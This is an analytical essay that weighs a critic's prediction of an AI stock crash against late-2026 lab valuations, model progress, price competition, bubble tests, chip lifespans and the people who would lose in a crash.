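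Investors are far from agreeing on what the AI labs are worth. Anthropic sold shares at $83 on 19 November, and they rose as high as $114.99 on the first day of trading, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two weeks later it was worth $1.4 trillion. OpenAI has had to give investors more time to commit to a funding round it had already cut to $20 billion. Dina reports that one investor in both labs told the Financial Times their valuations shouldn't be within 20% of each other.

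### Diminishing returns

Diehl's low valuation makes more sense if the models had nearly stopped improving, as he believed. A lab that only built bigger models would see its costs soar for ever smaller gains, much as he described. Under the scaling laws researchers have fitted to language models, prediction error falls by roughly the same percentage each time computing power is multiplied by a given amount. If a 10% cut in error takes eight times the original computing power, a second 10% cut takes 64 times and a third takes 512 times.

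But labs also change how they train models. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws alone would have suggested a slowdown, so better methods or data are probably responsible. Predicting code better doesn't necessarily mean doing office work better, but the measure doesn't depend on "vibes", which Diehl considered the usual basis for claims of progress.

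Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. In July 2025 Diehl listed an "inability to reason abstractly" among the models' limits. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

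Diehl's view of the models had already changed by February 2026, when he built the Lean library with Claude. He compared the model's remaining mistakes to those of a graduate student in their first semester of using such software. He still thought people were "decisively better" at making a proof readable, and his guidance helped cut one proof from 22 lines to seven, but he wrote that it was "not hard to project where this is going".

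For office work, customers' spending is better evidence than proofs. Anthropic had 950 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each in September 2025, and it reported 11,900 in its S-1, according to Tully. Some of them are surely following fashion, as Diehl would expect, but fashion alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise.

### Why better models may not bring profits

Diehl accepted that coding assistants help programmers, but called them a "financially dubious" business. He wrote that the companies selling them were losing a lot of money and depended on a few model suppliers, chiefly Anthropic. If a company charges $20 a month for its assistant and a heavy user runs up $30 in charges for the underlying model, the company loses $10 while the supplier takes in $30. Diehl may well have been right about the assistant companies, but their losses don't show that the supplier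 is losing money too. Those losses make the supplier's revenue less secure, because $10 of the $30 comes from the assistant company's investors, who may eventually stop paying.

Competition among suppliers creates a similar problem. Suppose a lab charges $2 for a task that costs it $1 to run. A few months later, another developer releases an open model, which anyone can download, that does the task almost as well, and cloud companies offer it for $1.10. If the lab has to cut its price to $1.20, its margin on each task falls from $1 to 20 cents, and it needs to sell five times as many tasks to earn what it did before. The lab's model is just as good, but customers now get most of the benefit. The lab can charge more again if it builds a better model, but that requires more research spending.

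In the July essay, Diehl mentioned reports of Chinese firms building very capable models for a tiny fraction of what American giants spend. He took these reports as a hint of what a crash would bring. They are also a better argument for low valuations than the slowdown is, because they apply even if AI progress continues.

The labs' results show some signs of this pressure. Dina reports that OpenAI's revenue recovered in the third quarter partly because of what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts. OpenAI's adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, though it shrank as a share of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted margin slipped from 19% to 15% in the same quarter. One quarter is too little to establish a trend. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic for customers while running the marketplaces through which it makes nearly half its sales.

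A price war would be especially dangerous for a lab with fixed costs. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing, and about 70% of that, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled, according to Tully. That is six and a half times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic will owe it even if prices fall.

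## The predicted crash and what markets have done since

Contracts that a lab can't cancel could turn a price war into a crash, and Diehl is certain that a crash is coming. In the June 2025 essay, he wrote that AI valuations were headed for "an inevitable and brutal correction". He didn't say when it would come, what would set it off or how far prices would fall. He ended the essay hoping that the crash wouldn't take "the chunk of the S&P500 with it", and in the July essay he explained why he would welcome a crash.

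### What would count as being right

Diehl's forecast has no date, so it can't be proved wrong. If AI shares rise for another five years, he can still say that the crash lies ahead. A crash many years from now wouldn't prove much either. Suppose shares in a volatile industry have a 5% chance each year of losing half their value. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such fall is about 64%, so someone who knew nothing about the industry could predict one and probably be right.

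Diehl's view that AI is worth tens of billions of dollars implies how far prices would fall, which makes his forecast easier to test. If the two leading labs, together priced at about $2.65 trillion, fell to $90 billion, they would lose 97% of their value. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American stock index, fell about 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. A 78% fall would still leave the two labs worth about $580 billion, far more than Diehl thinks the whole industry is worth.

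Diehl's main reasons for predicting a crash were that revenue can't justify the spending and that the models have nearly stopped improving. A war or a jump in interest rates could bring AI shares down without showing that he was right about either.

### Prices since the essays

| Date | Event | S&P 500 | Nvidia share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | First essay | 5,983 | $144 |
| 18 July 2025 | Second essay | 6,297 | $172 |
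| 29 October 2025 | Nvidia is the first company to reach $5 trillion | 6,891 | $207 |
| 5 November 2026 | AI sell-off | 7,354 | about $182 |
| 4 December 2026 | Nvidia delays its accounts | 7,297 | about $139 |

The S&P 500 has risen 22% since the first essay, in June, and 16% since the second. Someone who sold an index fund on the day of the first essay would need the index to fall 18% to buy back at the same price, and would have missed the dividends.

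Nvidia's shares seem to fit Diehl's prediction much better. They traded at $139.58 around noon on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%*) and ended the day slightly lower. That is below their price on either essay's date, although shareholders could have sold for more many times in between.

The first big fall of 2026 came in July. An index of 30 chip companies had doubled in the first half of the year, according to *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (van Doorn, 2026). *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) reports that it then lost 21% in its worst month since October 2008. That still left the index up 58% since the start of the year. *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (Axios, 2026) reports a more extreme case, the memory maker Sandisk, which had fallen 36% since early June but was still up nearly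 300% for the year.

The market recovered within about three months. Nvidia reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October, and the Nasdaq also set a record that month.

The next fall was broader. On 5 November the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025, losing 4.4%, and Nvidia lost 9.3%. AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the selling partly to the cost of borrowing for data centres and partly to the midterm elections, which had raised the prospect of governments pausing construction. It also mentioned critics who thought AI shares were in a bubble. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the hundred large companies in the Nasdaq-100 lost about $2.3 trillion in value that day.

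American indexes were at seven-month lows on 19 November, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). AI shares then recovered somewhat, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was back at 7,404 on 1 December. Three days later the index fell 1.47%, and Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

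The Nasdaq is now about 12% below its October record. Traders call any fall of more than 10% a correction, so by that definition the correction Diehl predicted has happened, but it has hardly been brutal. To match the dot-com crash, the index would have to fall 75% from its current level.

Investors also kept buying new AI shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, CBS News reported. SpaceX, a rocket company that also builds AI data centres, had set the previous record in June, when it raised about $75 billion. The Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July, during the chip sell-off.

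Press reports differ on what Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day of trading. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the same share price but arrived at $1.3 trillion. The two reports probably used different share counts, since staff and lenders can still claim new shares. Much of Anthropic's apparent fall from $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion in two weeks may therefore be due to differences in how the shares were counted.

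### One company's trouble or the whole sector's

Character.AI, a chatbot companion service once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That price is about 97% below the old valuation, the kind of fall Diehl's figures imply for the industry.

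But Character.AI was unusual in facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The Nasdaq set its record in the same month, so investors evidently didn't see the bankruptcy as a sign of trouble across AI. To support his prediction, Diehl would need to see companies with different products and legal histories fail at about the same time for lack of paying customers.

Nvidia's latest fall also has a cause specific to the company. On 4 December its shares lost 7.8% after a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late. Nvidia then confirmed the delay and admitted "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). The company is investigating whether Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive and has since returned, broke its code of conduct. One analyst told MarketWatch that the weaknesses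 didn't appear to have caused errors in the accounts.

From 5 November to 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly a quarter while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each fell by less than 1%, so most of that drop seems to be about Nvidia rather than AI. The 5 November sell-off was broader, hitting Nvidia's rival AMD, the chip-rental company CoreWeave, makers of power equipment and the Korean stock market at once. Even then, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2% to 4%.

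### Tests for a bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) proposes combining several of the tests economists use to judge whether prices have diverged from value. The most direct test estimates what an asset is worth from its future cash flows and compares that with its price. The paper calls the gap "residual exuberance", defined as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated value. It is zero when the two match and about 0.69 when the price is double the estimate. The test's weakness is that a small change in expected profit margins can shift the estimate enough to make the same lab look cheap or expensive.

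Other tests check for patterns in prices. One fits the equation Δy = α + βy, plus some terms for recent changes, where y is the last value of a series and Δy is its next change. If β is above zero, the series climbs faster the higher it gets. For example, if β is 0.1 and the other terms are zero, a company's price-to-sales ratio rises by 1 in the next period if it starts at 10, and by 2 if it starts at 20. Researchers repeat the test over many stretches of time to date the start and end of an episode. Another test checks whether prices accelerate towards a critical date while rising and falling more and more quickly. Neither test distinguishes a bubble from explosive growth in the business itself.

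Wang and Chen base their verdict, that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", on other people's research, and didn't run any of these tests themselves. They see the most risk in privately held labs, thinly profitable apps and speculative data centres, and think the prices of profitable chip companies are better supported. That judgement is reasonable, but the paper's equations add no evidence for it. They also cite a 2019 study by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely, especially when companies are issuing many new shares, but don't necessarily lead to poor average returns. So Diehl could be right that AI shares are dangerous, and investors could still do well on average by holding them.

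Profits are the best argument that prices are justified. Nvidia made about $125 billion over its last two quarters. At that rate, its $3.6 trillion market value on 19 November was only about 14 times a year's profit. In March, John Higgins of Capital Economics made a similar point about technology shares in general. Their prices had fallen so far relative to earnings that one could say the bubble had already burst (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). By Higgins's measure, their valuations had never been more than about half as stretched as in the dot-com boom.

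Higgins then asked whether the profits themselves were the bubble. If a chip costs Nvidia $25 to make and sells for $100, Nvidia makes $75 on it. If competition pushes the price down to $50, Nvidia makes only $25 per chip, even if it sells just as many. Ignoring other costs, its profit would fall by two-thirds, and a share price that was 14 times profit would then be 42 times profit. The low ratio is therefore reassuring only if Nvidia can keep its margins.

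*There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Dhaval Joshi's view that AI has produced a "rolling sequence of bubbles". Software shares rose because investors expected AI to improve software products, then crashed because AI agents might replace those products. Silver nearly tripled on hopes of demand from data centres, then fell back. Chip shares came next. Each time, investors discovered that they had misjudged who would profit from AI, and moved on.

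One objection is that markets are supposed to correct their mistakes. Joshi replies that ordinary corrections aren't this large or this fast. The market's moves in early July fit the theory well. According to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026), chip shares lost 12% in two days while the Dow Jones index of large companies hit a record, because investors were moving into software. The drop on 5 November fits the theory less well, because nearly everything fell together.

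If Joshi is right, the losses could come one industry at a time, and the single crash Diehl predicts might never happen. But Joshi also named three things that could make everything fall at once: sharply higher interest rates, a sudden end to AI spending, or a serious recession. In early December, investors expected the US central bank to raise rates the following week, and the economy had just lost jobs, although unemployment had fallen to 4%.

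### Whether a crash would help

In the July essay, Diehl argues that the dot-com crash killed companies with no business model and left behind fibre-optic lines and data centres at "fire sale" prices, which the real internet giants then used. He argues that an AI crash would likewise leave cheap servers, open models and research papers. Small teams could afford to compete, and engineers would leave the race for AGI to solve customers' problems.

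The history is partly right. Wang and Chen also conclude that the telecoms companies built fibre that eventually proved useful, though their timing and financing were often wrong. But the boom also helped the companies that later became giants. Google raised $25 million from venture capitalists in 1999, and Amazon sold several hundred million euros of bonds weeks before the market peaked. If the bubble had burst two years earlier, both might have struggled to survive.

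AI chips are less useful than fibre to whoever takes them over after a crash. Fibre lasts for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip can stop being worth running while it still works. Suppose an old chip uses $3 of electricity on a job that a new chip can do for $2.50, counting $1 of electricity and $1.50 towards its purchase price. The old chip is then too expensive to run even if its owner got it for free.

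Companies disagree about how soon this happens. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. That November, the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic. The same month, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that all of the company's Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, were rented out. He said that when a contract for some newer chips ended, CoreWeave had rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

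CoreWeave's evidence is stronger than a forecast because customers were paying to rent the chips. But CoreWeave has a financial interest in long chip lifespans, and old chips rent well partly because new ones are scarce. A crash would end the scarcity, so chips might lose value fastest when Diehl's small companies were buying them.

The estimates matter a great deal to the chips' current owners. Under Wang and Chen's payback rule, yearly revenue has to cover the purchase price divided by the chips' life in years, plus running costs and a return on the money invested. With $10 million in yearly running costs and a 10% annual return, $100 million of chips would have to bring in $40 million a year if they last five years, about $53 million if they last three, and $70 million if they last two.

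A fire sale would therefore give Diehl's small companies a few years of cheap computing before they needed new chips. They might gain more if new chips became cheaper. If a crash halved the price in the Nvidia example above, a startup could buy twice as much computing for the same money, for as long as the competition lasted. The buildings and power connections would also survive, and could be the most valuable assets left, because developers now wait a long time for permits and grid connections.

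Open models would survive a crash too, but they are already available without one. The companies that release them often pay for them with money from the boom. On 1 December 2026 alone, Amazon unveiled an open model called Ergo and Nvidia unveiled Nemotron 4. After a crash, small companies could keep using the existing models but might wait longer for better ones.

Workers freed by a crash would also need new employers. AI now takes most venture funding, and investors who had just lost heavily on it would probably be slow to back small AI companies, even those with sensible plans. Venture funding took years to recover after 2000. Diehl's argument works best for the survivors several years after a crash, and he says little about the years before that recovery.

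### Who would lose

Diehl expects "a painful reckoning for the speculators, but a liberation for the builders", but many of the people who lost money would be ordinary savers who are neither. The S&P 500 lost about 49% in the dot-com crash, which reduced $100,000 in an index fund to about $51,000. A saver with $100,000 in such a fund lost $4,400 on 5 November 2026 alone. A crash was always unlikely to spare the S&P 500, because AI companies are among the largest in it.

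Some speculators might avoid losses, since the labs' earliest investors could still sell at a profit after a steep fall. SpaceX and Anthropic were not yet in the S&P 500 in November. When they join, funds that track the index will have to buy their shares at the market price, which will shift some of the risk from earlier investors to ordinary savers.

Lenders would suffer too, and those who lent against chips would probably lose more than holders of Microsoft's bonds.

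A crash would also hurt the people building AI. Many engineers at AI companies take part of their pay in shares, so they could lose their savings and their jobs at the same time. Electricians and construction workers also depend on AI spending, which according to AP drives much of US economic growth. After the dot-com crash, American unemployment rose from about 4% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in mid-2003.
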